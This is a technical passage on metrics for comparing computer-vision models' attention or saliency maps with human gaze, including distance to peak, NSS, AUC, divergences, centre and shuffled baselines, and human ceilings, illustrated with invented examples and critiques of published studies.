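*Gaze Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* reports the median distance because a few very large errors could distort the mean. In a gaze check, however, the median is too insensitive to large errors and would not show Model B's ten misses at all. Researchers should report the median together with a high percentile, and preferably plot all the distances. To compare two models on the same frames, they can use a rank-based test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which *GazeFlow* uses because its frame scores include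 many extreme values.

Some of the largest distances come from flaws in the gaze data. When a person looks at something outside the camera's view, the recording may place the gaze point on the border of the frame, as *GazeFlow* found. If the cook glances at a shelf above the frame while the model's map stays on the tomato, the distance can be several hundred pixels. The researcher should remove frames with gaze points exactly on the border before looking for faults in the model.

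### When the peak is a poor summary of the map

The distance can change sharply when a map has two peaks of nearly equal height. If a map has a value of 0.051 on the tomato and 0.050 on a bowl 200 pixels away, a slight change in lighting can move the highest point to the bowl. If the cook is looking at the tomato, the distance then jumps from 0 to 200 pixels, although the map has hardly changed.

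One remedy is to find the two or three highest peaks, at least a few patches apart, and use the one nearest to gaze. This makes the test easier to pass. A single random peak has a 2.6% chance of falling within 50 pixels of a given gaze point, but the chance that at least one of three does is 7.5%. The researcher has to fix the number of peaks in advance and use the same number for every model and control.

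Several patches can share the highest value, especially if the map was saved as an ordinary image with only 256 levels of brightness. Most software then returns the first of them in reading order. If the tied patches cover a pan four patches wide and four high, the software returns the top left patch, which is 86 pixels from the middle of the pan. Enlarging the map by repeating values causes a smaller error of the same kind, because each patch becomes a block of equal pixels and the software returns the block's top left corner. Averaging the positions of all the tied pixels fixes both problems if they form a single region.

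The smoothing that Yamamoto and colleagues used makes an artefact less likely to become the peak. Their averaging square covers the area of four patches, so an isolated patch with a value of 1 drops to 0.25, while a two-by-two group of patches with values of 0.3 stays at 0.3 and becomes the peak. A strong enough artefact will still remain after smoothing, so it is still necessary to search for artefacts.

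Another option is to measure the distance from gaze to the map's centre of mass, the average of all positions in the map weighted by their values. The centre of mass barely moves when two peaks swap, but it can lie away from both. If the map has equal peaks on the tomato and the bowl, the centre of mass lies halfway between them, on a bare patch of chopping board. With gaze on the tomato, the distance is then 100 pixels in every frame, and that number doesn't show that the map has a peak exactly on the tomato.

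Low values spread over the background also pull the centre of mass towards the middle of the frame. Stoiber and Lassen use the peak for this reason, and warn that the centre of mass understates the angular error when people look away from the middle. In the worked example, if half of the map's total weight is in the peak patch at (480, 360) and the other half is spread evenly over the frame, whose centre is at (320, 240), the centre of mass is at (400, 300), exactly where the cook was looking. Using it instead of the peak reduces the measured distance from 100 pixels to zero.

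A compromise is to take the centre of mass of only the region around the peak, such as the connected patches with at least 90% of the peak's value. This handles plateaus and reduces the rounding error without letting the background or a second object affect the result.

### Large objects and small gaps

A distance in pixels doesn't reflect where objects begin and end. When a cook opens a fridge, their gaze may be on the handle while the map peaks on the lower half of the door, 250 pixels away but still on the object in use. On a chopping board, a peak only 40 pixels from the gaze point may be on a different object.

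If the object the person is looking at has been outlined, the researcher can measure the distance from the peak to the object's edge, counting it as zero when the peak is inside. The peak on the fridge door then scores 0 instead of 250 pixels. The peak on the chopping board scores its distance from the edge of the tomato, so the researcher can see that it missed.

This version favours large objects. If the gaze point falls on the worktop, almost any peak in the lower half of the frame scores zero. The share of the frame that each object covers is the chance that a random peak would score zero, so it should appear next to the result.

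The outlines have to come from a labelled sample or from software, and software may not reliably outline the objects for which this measure is most useful. *GazeFlow* used automatic outlines to measure how much of its network's attention fell on the hand and the object in use. For "cut", "put", "take" and "turn", between 25% and 50% of the attention fell on the object. For "open" and "close", most of it fell on what the software had marked as background. The network may have attended elsewhere, or the software may have failed to outline drawers and doors. Checking a few dozen of these outlines by eye would show which explanation is right.

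## Scoring the whole map

The distance to peak can be the same for a map with nearly all its weight on the tomato and one that peaks there but spreads over the whole kitchen. Researchers tell them apart with scores that use every cell. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compare eight of these scores in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* Most of the scores come from research on predicting gaze, which uses "saliency map" in its older sense, but they work just as well on an attention map or a Grad-CAM map.

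In the formulas below, M(u) and G(u) are the values of the model map and the gaze map at position u.

### Scores that work with a single gaze point

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how far the model map rises above its own average at the places where people looked. If there are N gaze points g₁, g₂ and so on, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the map,

NSS = (1/N) × the sum over all gaze points of (M(gₙ) − μ) / σ

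An NSS score of 0 is chance, and a score of 1 means people looked at places one standard deviation above the map's average. The scores of 1.23 and 0.50 that Karim and colleagues gave for traffic clips were NSS scores. A map scores lower if it also marks places where nobody looked, because the extra weight makes the places people did look at stand out less.

With one gaze point per frame, NSS varies widely from frame to frame. A 14 by 14 map with all its weight in one cell scores 14.0 if the gaze point is in that cell and −0.07 if it isn't. Maps like this could miss the gaze point in nine frames out of ten and still average 1.33, so it helps to look at the spread over frames as well as the mean.

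AUC-Judd measures how well the map separates the places people looked at from everywhere else. The researcher picks a threshold and finds the share of gaze points above it (hits) and the share of other pixels above it (false alarms). Lowering the threshold traces a curve of hits against false alarms, and the score is the area under that curve. A perfect map scores 1 and chance is 0.5. With one gaze point, the score is the share of other pixels with a lower value than that point, counting ties as half.

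AUC-Judd depends only on the order of a map's values, so squaring a map leaves its score unchanged. This makes the metric useful for comparing attention weights with Grad-CAM values. But the score doesn't reflect how much higher the value is at the gaze point, so a map with 0.051 there and 0.050 everywhere else gets a perfect score.

### Scores that need a gaze map

Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

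r = sum of (M(u) − μ)(G(u) − ν) / √(sum of (M(u) − μ)² × sum of (G(u) − ν)²)

Here ν is the mean of the gaze map. The correlation is 1 if the model map is a scaled copy of the gaze map and negative if the model map tends to be low where gaze is high. The correlation penalises extra weight and missing weight equally. Bylinskii and colleagues describe NSS as roughly the same measure calculated from points, and the two measures rank gaze predictors very similarly.

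The remaining scores treat the maps as probabilities, so the researcher first divides each map by its total. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(G‖M) = sum of G(u) × log(G(u) / M(u))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. It rises most when the model map is close to zero where people looked. If the map is exactly zero there, the divergence is infinite, so software adds a tiny constant, whose size affects the result. A cell with 5% of the gaze and no model weight adds 1.65 to the divergence with the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues give (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but only 0.66 with a constant of 10⁻⁷. This can matter for Grad-CAM maps, which can have many cells that are exactly zero.

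This helps explain why Wang and Vallejo's comparison of GPT-4o's maps with students' gaze gave such varied results. The divergence was 0.59 for one picture and 4.16 for another, and they link the high values to widely spread gaze. GPT-4o's maps consisted of blurred discs, so much of each map was probably almost empty, and scattered gaze would often land in those areas.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the gaze map G and the model's map M. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) trains a robot's network to reduce KL(G‖M), which pushes its attention to cover everywhere people looked. Their earlier *Gaze-VLM* (2025) uses KL(M‖G), which pushes attention away from places where people didn't look. A model map that covers only half of the gazed region can score well on KL(M‖G) and badly on KL(G‖M).

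Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the infinity and the choice of order. It compares each map with their average, A = (M + G)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(M‖A) + ½ KL(G‖A)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that don't overlap. Jensen–Shannon similarity is 1 − JSD. Chi-square similarity behaves much like it. It is 1 minus the sum of (M(u) − G(u))² / (M(u) + G(u)), and runs from 1 down to −1. Histogram intersection, a simpler overlap score, adds up the smaller of the two values at each position.

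With any of these scores, a model that puts its weight on the cell next to the gazed one does little better than one that puts it on the other side of the frame, unless blurring makes the maps overlap. Earth mover's distance is smaller for a near miss, because it is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. It is slow to calculate on full-size images, but a 14 by 14 grid keeps the calculation small.

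All the scores in this group depend on the width of the blur in the gaze map.

### Top-k overlap

Studies that train models on gaze have begun to report how well the k patches the model attends to most match gaze, usually with k = 10. In their robot study, Pani and Yang measure this match as the share of the gaze map's weight that falls inside those patches. Their example grid has 16 by 16 patches, so ten patches chosen at random would hold 3.9% of the weight on average. The study used gaze predicted by Lai and colleagues' network rather than recorded gaze.

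In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang report the share of the model's top ten patches that lie within the gazed region. This percentage is not comparable to the robot study's. If gaze covers only four patches and the model's top ten include all four, the overlap is 100% by the robot study's definition and 40% by *Gaze-VLM*'s.

Top-k overlap also works with a single gaze point. A frame is then a hit if the point is in one of the top k patches. The metric ignores the order of the patches within the top k and everything below them.

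### Two maps on a small grid

In this invented example, each map has 16 cells, and each number is a cell's percentage of the map's total weight. The gaze point is in the second cell of the second row, but every other cell in the gaze map also has some weight.

| Row | Gaze map | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 25, 5, 5 | 0, 60, 40, 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
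| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 6, 10 |

Map A puts all its weight on the gazed cell and its neighbour. Map B is almost flat, with a faint peak in the opposite corner. Map B's distance to peak is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 cells, while Map A's is zero.

To calculate Map B's correlation, we first subtract the mean, 6.25, from every cell in both maps. The gaze map then has 18.75 in the gazed cell and −1.25 in the rest, and Map B has 3.75 in the corner and −0.25 in the rest. Multiplying the maps cell by cell gives −4.69 for the gazed cell, −4.69 for the corner and 0.31 for each of the other 14. These 16 products add up to −5. The denominator is √(375 × 15) = 75, so the correlation is −5/75 ≈ −0.07. The same steps give 0.82 for Map A.

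Jensen–Shannon similarity reverses the ranking. A cell where only one map has weight adds half of that weight to the divergence. Map A has no weight in 14 cells that each have 5% of the gaze, which adds 14 × 0.025 = 0.35. The other two cells add 0.17, so the divergence is 0.52 and the similarity is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. Map B is close to the gaze map in nearly every cell and scores 0.94.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Uniform map |
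|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to peak, in cells (lower is better) | 0 | 2.8 | no peak |
| NSS | 3.18 | −0.26 | 0 |
| AUC-Judd | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | −0.07 | 0 |
| KL(G‖M), base 2 (lower is better) | infinite | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gaze in the top cell | 25% | 5% | 6% |

The uniform map has 6.25% in every cell, so it contains no information about where anything is. It still gets the best similarity and KL divergence scores in the table. Its NSS and correlation are undefined and count as zero by convention.

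Correlation has a different weakness. If Map B's faint peak moved from the corner to the gazed cell, its correlation would rise from −0.07 to 1.00, even though 90% of its weight would still be elsewhere. Its similarity would rise only from 0.94 to 0.97.

### Why the scores disagree

Bylinskii and colleagues found the same disagreements in real gaze data from 39 people who looked at 300 photographs. They blanked out a random quarter of the pixels with above-average values in the full gaze maps. The correlation with the original map fell only from 1 to 0.85, but the KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, which was worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map.

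One person's gaze map had a correlation of 0.53 with the gaze of the other viewers, compared with zero for the uniform map. Their histogram intersection scores were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.33. On KL divergence, where lower is better, the uniform map scored 2.09 and the one-person map 6.19. A single person doesn't look at much of the picture, and KL divergence heavily penalizes a map that gives little or no probability to places where others looked.

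For general benchmarks of gaze prediction, Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or correlation, because both treat extra and missing weight equally and make few assumptions about the map. They recommend KL divergence for models designed to output probabilities. An action recogniser's saliency map isn't designed to represent probabilities, so NSS or correlation suits a gaze check better. NSS is the better fit of the two for egocentric video, where each frame has only one gaze point.

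Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) explain in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* why no map can win on every score. They invented a probability distribution for where people look, so the right answer was known exactly, and derived five different maps from it. Then they drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations and scored each map seven ways. Each map came first only on the scores it was made for. The distribution itself is best for NSS, and also for AUC-Judd, for which any map with the same order of values does equally well. Correlation and KL divergence need a blurred copy, because they compare the map with gaze points that the researcher has blurred. (Shuffled AUC, which corrects for centre bias, needs yet another map.)

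They also tested six gaze predictors on 1,003 photographs. All seven scores ranked the predictors in the same order when each score was computed from the type of map suited to it. Much of the earlier disagreement between the scores had come from the format of the maps.

A researcher running a gaze check can follow only part of this advice. The researcher can reasonably blur the model map with the same Gaussian as the gaze map before calculating correlation or KL divergence, provided that every model and control gets the same blur. But Kümmerer and colleagues also used recorded gaze to adjust most of the predictors' values and add a centre bias. An action recogniser's map adjusted in this way would no longer be independent of gaze.

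### Three networks on birds, X-rays and faces

The study by Stefani and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. They compared three kinds of network: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, a vision transformer (ViT) and Vision Mamba. Vision Mamba reads the patches of an image as a sequence in both directions, carrying a running summary from one patch to the next instead of comparing every patch with every other. The researchers took versions of all three pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained them on each new task without gaze data.

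The 5,794 test photographs of birds came from the dataset of Rong and colleagues. The 107 test X-rays showed normal chests, pneumonia or heart failure, and the gaze data came from one radiologist. For the faces, 20 people looked freely at 120 photographs for three seconds each.

A second copy of the ViT was trained with a frozen backbone, so only the class token and the final classification layer could change. Vision Mamba was frozen in the same way. The table gives Jensen–Shannon similarity followed by correlation, averaged over the test images.

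| Network and map | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ViT, relevance propagation | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Frozen ViT, relevance propagation | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
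| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

(Ablation-CAM weights each feature grid by how far the label's score falls when the grid is switched off.)

On birds and faces, both scores rank the networks in the same order, with ResNet-50 first and Vision Mamba last. Similarity between two networks' maps doesn't show that either matches human gaze. On birds, for example, the ViT's maps correlate more strongly with ResNet-50's maps (0.74) than with gaze (0.60).

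Two maps can correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter. In the example faces that Stefani and colleagues print, people look mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps are strongest around the mouth and cheeks. Yet the model's average correlation with gaze on faces is about 0.7. Both maps are presumably higher on the face than on the background, which alone produces a good deal of correlation.

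### The chest X-ray result

On X-rays, Vision Mamba has the highest similarity in the table, 0.82, but its correlation is practically zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the network finds the right region, but that the intensities within it don't follow the radiologist's gaze.

If that were so, the correlation should normally be well above zero, because it is computed over the whole image and marking the right region raises it. Suppose two maps are zero outside the same half of an image, and inside that half their values vary independently, with a standard deviation of half their mean. Their correlation over the whole image is 0.67. With moderate variation like this, the correlation gets close to zero only when the shared region covers nearly the whole image.

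A simpler explanation is that both maps are diffuse. A radiologist checking for several conditions has to look over much of the chest, so a model map spread over the whole image will overlap with that gaze whatever the network is doing. Map B in the small grid also has high similarity and a correlation near zero, and it marks the wrong corner.

The obvious check is to score a uniform map against the same gaze maps, and Stefani and colleagues report no such score. There is some reason to expect that it would do well. The squared difference between two maps is

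sum of (M − G)² = sum of (M − μ)² + sum of (G − μ)² − 2 × sum of (M − μ)(G − μ)

After scaling, both maps have the same mean, μ. For a uniform map, only the middle term remains. If a model map's correlation with gaze is zero or negative, the last term can't reduce the total, so the uniform map is at least as close to the gaze map as the model map is. Jensen–Shannon similarity weights the differences in another way, so this doesn't prove that a uniform map would score above 0.82.

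The diffuse explanation is more likely than the original interpretation, though only the missing scores could settle it. On the 976 training X-rays, the average correlation was −0.14, which means that the map tended to be lower where the radiologist looked more. That is hard to reconcile with finding the right region. The original interpretation could still be right, because Stefani and colleagues describe Vision Mamba's maps as highly localised, with bright points. A few extremely bright pixels can dominate a correlation while holding very little of the map's total weight, so the rest of the map could still match the radiologist's region. Blurring the map before calculating the correlation would test this.

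The published Jensen–Shannon similarities also don't fit the formula Stefani and colleagues print. By that formula, the divergence can never exceed half of the chi-square sum. Vision Mamba's chi-square similarity on the X-rays is 0.874, so the sum is 0.126 and the Jensen–Shannon similarity should be at least 0.937. The published values fit 1 minus the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. The SciPy software library returns this square root by default. If Stefani and colleagues used it, the lowest possible score is 0.17 instead of 0, and their values can't be compared with similarities from the printed formula. Map B in the small grid would then score 0.80 and the uniform map 0.81.

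Stefani and colleagues subtract each map's minimum before scaling it. This would set every value in a uniform map to zero, so a researcher who wants to add one to this analysis has to skip the subtraction.

The frozen ViT raises the same problem. On X-rays, freezing raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.65, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%, a difference of eight images out of 107. Stefani and colleagues suggest that keeping the original features may give more stable and meaningful explanations of medical images. But the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04, so the frozen network's map no longer followed gaze. On birds and faces, freezing lowered both scores. The gain on X-rays appeared only in measures on which a diffuse map can score well.

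Only Vision Mamba and the frozen ViT have correlations near zero on X-rays, and they are also the two least accurate networks there (Vision Mamba got 63.6% right). Both learned their internal features from everyday photographs and could not adapt them to X-rays. Those features may respond weakly all over an X-ray, which would produce diffuse maps, but the study doesn't test this.

### Choosing a score

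Researchers should choose the score before they see any results, as with the method for extracting the map. A second score can guard against the known weakness of the main one.

| Question | Score to use | Score to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model's strongest point where the person looked? | Distance to peak | NSS |
| Does the gazed place rank above the rest of the frame? | AUC-Judd | NSS |
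| Does the map rise and fall with gaze? | Correlation, or NSS with one gaze point | Jensen–Shannon similarity |
| Does the map cover every place people looked at? | KL(G‖M) | KL(G‖M) of a uniform map |
| How much do the two maps overlap? | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Correlation, and the similarity of a uniform map |
| Do the model's few strongest patches hold the gaze? | Top-k overlap | The overlap of k random patches |
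| How far is the model's weight from the gaze? | Earth mover's distance | Correlation |

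## Setting baselines and a human ceiling

Suppose a researcher runs a gaze check on cooking clips of 640 by 480 pixels, and the model's peak is on average 90 pixels from the cook's gaze point. A random point would be about 230 pixels away, but the center of the frame is only 85 pixels away on average. The model therefore does better than random guessing but slightly worse than always choosing the center.

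These numbers are invented, but real models have also predicted gaze less accurately than the image centre does. Huang and colleagues tested three saliency models, in the older sense of models that predict gaze, on GTEA Gaze Plus. Their predictions were 14.7 to 19.9 degrees from the recorded gaze, while the image centre was 8.6 degrees from it.

The centre does well because of centre bias, the tendency of gaze to fall near the middle of the image whatever the image shows. In egocentric video, the camera turns with the head. A cook looking at the tomato turns their head as well as their eyes, which brings the tomato towards the middle of the frame. Tavakoli and colleagues add that people tend to line up their head and eyes with their hands when they handle something. Nozawa and colleagues found that many attention heads are also biased towards the middle. If gaze and the attention peak both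 stay near the middle, they will be close together even if they are unrelated.

### Six baselines

The table continues the invented example, in which the model's own distance is 90 pixels.

| Baseline | Mean distance in pixels | What a clearly better model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 230 | The peak could be anywhere |
| Image centre | 85 | Gaze and peak both just stay near the middle |
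| Average gaze position in other people's videos | 78 | The peak just marks where cooks usually look |
| Model's peak against gaze from other clips | 118 | The peak would match gaze from any clip equally well |
| Untrained copy of the network | 140 | The architecture or the map method produces the match |
| Hand detector | 110 | A simple visual cue is enough |

**Average gaze.** Cooks look at the worktop, which is usually below the centre of the frame. Tavakoli and colleagues averaged the gaze in their training videos into one map and used it for every test frame. On three sets of cooking videos, this map reached an AUC of 0.885 to 0.893, compared with 0.784 to 0.829 for a Gaussian blob in the centre. It also beat an earlier gaze predictor that used hand positions and head movement (0.867). In a driving game, the centred blob was slightly better, so both baselines are worth reporting. The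 average should come from other people's videos, so that the gaze being tested is not part of its own baseline.

A shuffled-gaze baseline compares the model's peaks with the gaze from another clip, keeping that clip's frames in their original order. If the distance between peak and gaze stays the same after the swap, the model's peak isn't following anything specific to the clip. A stricter version uses gaze from other people's clips of the same action, since the tomato may be in roughly the same place in every "cut tomato" clip.

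**An untrained copy** of the network has the same layers but random weights, and the researcher extracts its map in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues used random weights to see whether a map changes, but here the researcher checks whether its distance from gaze changes. Several random copies are better than one, because each copy's map may be biased toward a different location. Comparing the model with a copy trained only on photographs also shows how much of its agreement with gaze came from learning actions.

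Huang and colleagues ran a partial version of this control when testing whether their network could find the object a person would look at next. They randomised only the weights that combine the feature grids and kept the trained features. The share of peaks on the correct object fell from 86.8% to 9.4%, about the same as for random positions.

**A simple detector.** Motion is a weak cue in egocentric video, because everything in the picture moves when the wearer's head turns. On the cooking videos, Tavakoli and colleagues found that a motion map had an AUC of 0.675 to 0.702, well below the centred blob's. In a video game with a fixed background, motion had a higher NSS than the blob (0.98 against 0.73) but a lower AUC. Hand outlines scored below chance on the cooking videos, so beating a hand detector proves little. A detector that marks both the hand and the object it holds would be a harder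 test.

### Why a moving peak can lose to a fixed point

In the example, the model loses to the centre, but its peak is much closer to the right clip's gaze (90 pixels) than to gaze from other clips (118). So the peak does follow the cook's gaze to some extent. To see how this is possible, let p be the peak and g the gaze point, and write p̄ and ḡ for their average positions. The average squared distance between them is

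mean of |p − g|² = |p̄ − ḡ|² + Var(p) + Var(g) − 2 Cov(p, g)

Var(p) and Var(g) measure how widely the peak and the gaze move, and Cov(p, g) measures how much they move together. A fixed point at the average gaze position has a mean squared distance from gaze of Var(g). The model does better than that point only if 2 Cov(p, g) is larger than Var(p) + |p̄ − ḡ|². If the peaks have the same average position and spread as gaze, their correlation with gaze has to exceed 0.5, so a model with a correlation of 0.4 does worse than the fixed point even though its peaks carry information about where the cook is looking.

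Shuffling removes the covariance between the peak and the gaze point and leaves the other terms roughly unchanged, so it tests whether the two are related at all. Comparing the model with the centre baseline tests whether the peak is a good estimate of the gaze point. A model that passes only the shuffling test supports a weaker claim, such as "the peak tends to move with gaze".

### Centre and random walk in *GazeFlow*

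*GazeFlow* compares gaze predictors with two baselines that ignore the image. The first always predicts the centre of the frame or, for scores that need a whole map, a centred Gaussian as wide as the spread of gaze in the training videos. The second is a random walk whose steps from frame to frame are scaled to those of human gaze. It tests how well a prediction can score through lifelike movement alone.

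| Mean angular error | EGTEA | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 16.34° | 14.38° |
| Centre | 16.07° | 13.92° |
| *GazeFlow* | 9.01° | 10.46° |

*GazeFlow*'s error is 44% lower than the centre baseline's on EGTEA but only 25% lower on Ego4D. Its AUC on Ego4D is high, at 0.958, but a centred Gaussian already scores 0.930.

The walk behind the published error of 16 degrees must have continued from its own last position at each step, although the paper's appendix describes each step as starting from the recorded gaze in the previous frame. Gaze in EGTEA moves an average of 12.5 pixels per frame, so a walk that restarted from the recorded gaze each time would be off by only a few degrees.

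*GazeFlow* also reports a real case like the invented one. EgoM2P, a network pretrained on eight egocentric datasets, generates possible gaze paths for a video. On EGTEA, its paths were on average 147 pixels from the recorded gaze, compared with 135 pixels for the centre. But when the researchers combined 50 of its paths into a heatmap, the heatmap's angular error was 13.18 degrees, lower than the centre's 16.07. Combining the paths probably cancels much of their spread, which is Var(p) in the formula.

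Choosing the best of the 50 paths by comparing them with the recorded gaze cuts the random walk's error from 207 to 105 pixels. This beats the centre baseline, even though the random walk doesn't use the video. Any baseline should therefore get as many attempts as the model.

### Shuffled AUC

Ordinary AUC compares gaze points with places all over the image. Shuffled AUC takes the comparison places from gaze on other images. A map that marks only the centre then scores about 0.5, because the comparison places are just as central as the gaze points.

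The correction can favor a map that doesn't peak where people looked most. Kümmerer and colleagues show that the best map for shuffled AUC is the probability of looking at each place in this image divided by the probability of looking there in images generally. Suppose the middle of the frame gets 50% of gaze in one clip and 60% in the others, while a bowl near the edge gets 20% in that clip and 5% in the others. The ratios are 0.83 for the middle and 4 for the bowl, so the best map peaks on the bowl, although people looked at the middle more than twice as often. A researcher therefore shouldn't correct a map this way before measuring its distance to peak. A model that correctly marks a tomato in the middle of the frame also gets little credit from shuffled AUC, so a low score in cooking videos doesn't always mean the model marked the wrong place.

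### When AUC and distance disagree about the centre

An older set of results shows that a model can beat the centre baseline on one score and lose to it on another. *Connecting Gaze, Scene, and Attention* (Chong, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) used GazeFollow, a dataset of photographs of people that is unrelated to *GazeFlow*. The correct answers are annotators' judgements of where the person in the picture was looking, not eye-tracker recordings.

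| Method | AUC | Distance | Distance to the nearest annotator's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.504 | 0.484 | 0.391 |
| Centre | 0.633 | 0.313 | 0.230 |
| Judd saliency model | 0.711 | 0.337 | 0.250 |
| Original GazeFollow network | 0.878 | 0.190 | 0.113 |
| Network of Chong and colleagues | 0.896 | 0.187 | 0.112 |

(Distances are shares of the image size, and lower is better.)

The 2009 Judd model predicts where someone viewing the photograph will look. It does better than the centre baseline on AUC but worse on both distance measures. AUC depends on how the target ranks against the whole image, while distance depends only on the highest-scoring point.

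If the target is always 30 units from the centre of a square image 100 units wide, always predicting the centre gives a distance of 30. A map that fades outwards from the centre ranks the target above everything more than 30 units out, or 72% of the image, so its AUC is 0.72. A saliency map might instead mark four objects equally strongly, one of them the target, with each covering 5% of the image. The target then outranks the unmarked 80% of the image and ties with the other 20%, so the AUC is 0.90. But the saliency map doesn't distinguish among the four objects, so its peak is on the target only one time in four. If the other objects are 50 units from the target, the average distance is 37.5, worse than the centre's 30.

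Chong and colleagues found another disagreement between metrics when they changed their network's output grid to 15 by 15 cells. AUC dropped from 0.896 to 0.778, while distance rose only slightly, from 0.187 to 0.194. So a researcher has to score each baseline with the same metric they report for the model.

### What remains after removing centre bias

*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) measures how much a gaze predictor improves on a centre baseline. Sirotkina recorded 2,993 American adults through their own webcams as they looked at 83 news images for five seconds each, collecting 11.4 million gaze points. She tested four deep networks trained on human attention and two older detectors that respond mainly to contrast, and repeated the test on laboratory recordings of 15 people.

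In the table, "raw" means ordinary AUC and "corrected" means shuffled AUC. The last column gives the model's lead over the centre in shuffled AUC, as a share of the lead of a map built from the gaze of 256 other viewers. (This comparison covers only 35 of the images.)

| Map | News, raw | News, corrected | Laboratory, raw | Share of the 256 viewers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.715 | 0.502 | 0.828 | 0% |
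| DeepGazeIIE | 0.692 | 0.534 | 0.905 | 71% |
| TranSalNet-Dense | 0.689 | 0.541 | 0.881 | 81% |
| TranSalNet-Res | 0.688 | 0.540 | 0.879 | 80% |
| UNISAL | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.878 | 106% |
| Spectral Residual | 0.563 | 0.522 | 0.678 | 49% |
| Fine-Grained | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.643 | 28% |

On the laboratory dataset, the four deep networks score 0.050 to 0.077 higher than the centre baseline. Three of them had been trained on that dataset, which probably helped. On the news images, the centre baseline beats all six models on the raw score. After the correction, all six score higher than the baseline, the deep networks by 0.03 to 0.04 and the older detectors by 0.01 to 0.02. The ranking also changes, and DeepGazeIIE drops from first among the deep networks to last. When Sirotkina divided each map by the model's average map, the deep networks' corrected scores rose to between 0.552 and 0.560, as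 Kümmerer and colleagues' theory would suggest.

The centre won on the news images because their content was a poorer guide to the recorded gaze, not because people at home looked at the centre more. A circle around the centre held 46% of gaze on the news images, compared with 67% in the laboratory. Webcam error may partly explain the result, since the median error was 3.72 degrees, an eighth of the width of the image. Sirotkina argues against this explanation because the centre also wins among the tenth of viewers with the smallest error. But she measures error as the distance between a viewer's average gaze position and everyone else's, which detects a steady offset but not random scatter, so the question remains open.

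None of these models recognises actions. Still, if a report gives only an AUC of 0.69 with gaze for an action recogniser's map, readers can't tell whether the map does worse than a blob in the middle.

### The human ceiling

Even a perfect model can't match every person's gaze, because people don't all look at the same place. The human ceiling estimates the best realistic score by testing each viewer against a gaze map built from the others, as Mathe and Sminchisescu did for film and sports clips. The model's result can then be placed between baseline and ceiling:

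share of the possible gain = (baseline distance − model distance) / (baseline distance − ceiling distance)

If the centre is 85 pixels from gaze and the other viewers' peak is 45 pixels away, a model at 65 pixels achieves half the possible gain over the centre. A model at 90 pixels scores −12.5% because it is farther from gaze than the centre is.

The ceiling depends on how many viewers' gaze goes into the map. In Sirotkina's data, the gaze of one other viewer gave a shuffled AUC of 0.517. Eight viewers gave 0.533, 32 gave 0.542 and 256 gave 0.550. On the same images, DeepGazeIIE scored 0.536, which is better than the eight-viewer ceiling but clearly worse than the 256-viewer one. UNISAL scored 0.553, higher than the largest group. The ceiling is therefore a reference point and not a true maximum, and researchers should report how many viewers they used.

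### Substitutes for a ceiling in egocentric video

Egocentric video has no such ceiling because each frame has only one wearer. Tavakoli and colleagues report a "human upper-bound" with an AUC of 0.97 and an NSS of 19.95, but they computed it by comparing each gaze point with a blurred copy of itself. On their 20 by 20 grid, a map with all its weight in the right cell has an NSS of √399 ≈ 19.97. The upper bound therefore reflects the grid and doesn't measure how well one person's gaze predicts another's, although they take it as evidence of a large gap between models and people.

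There are several partial substitutes:

- **Viewers of the same video.** The researcher can show the clips to a group and calculate an ordinary ceiling from their gaze, as long as the model is also scored against the viewers and not the wearer. Boujut and colleagues' recordings are of this kind.
- **Guesses about the wearer's gaze.** Tavakoli and colleagues had one person guess the gaze point in every test frame of a sandwich-making dataset. The guesses had an NSS of 2.21, compared with 1.47 for the average gaze map. In their separate test with five people, the average correlation between two people's clicks ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across four videos. Guesses show what people can work out from the picture, but people may do it worse than a good network.
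- **The object in use.** The distance from gaze to the centre of the annotated object, measured on the labelled sample, can stand in for the ceiling.
- **The best gaze predictor.** If a network predicts gaze to within 9 degrees on the same frames, the video contains at least enough information for that. A better network could lower the figure tomorrow, so it isn't a limit.

The object's distance is the most relevant of these to a gaze check because it comes from the action itself. The others show how predictable gaze is.

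### Counting people, not frames

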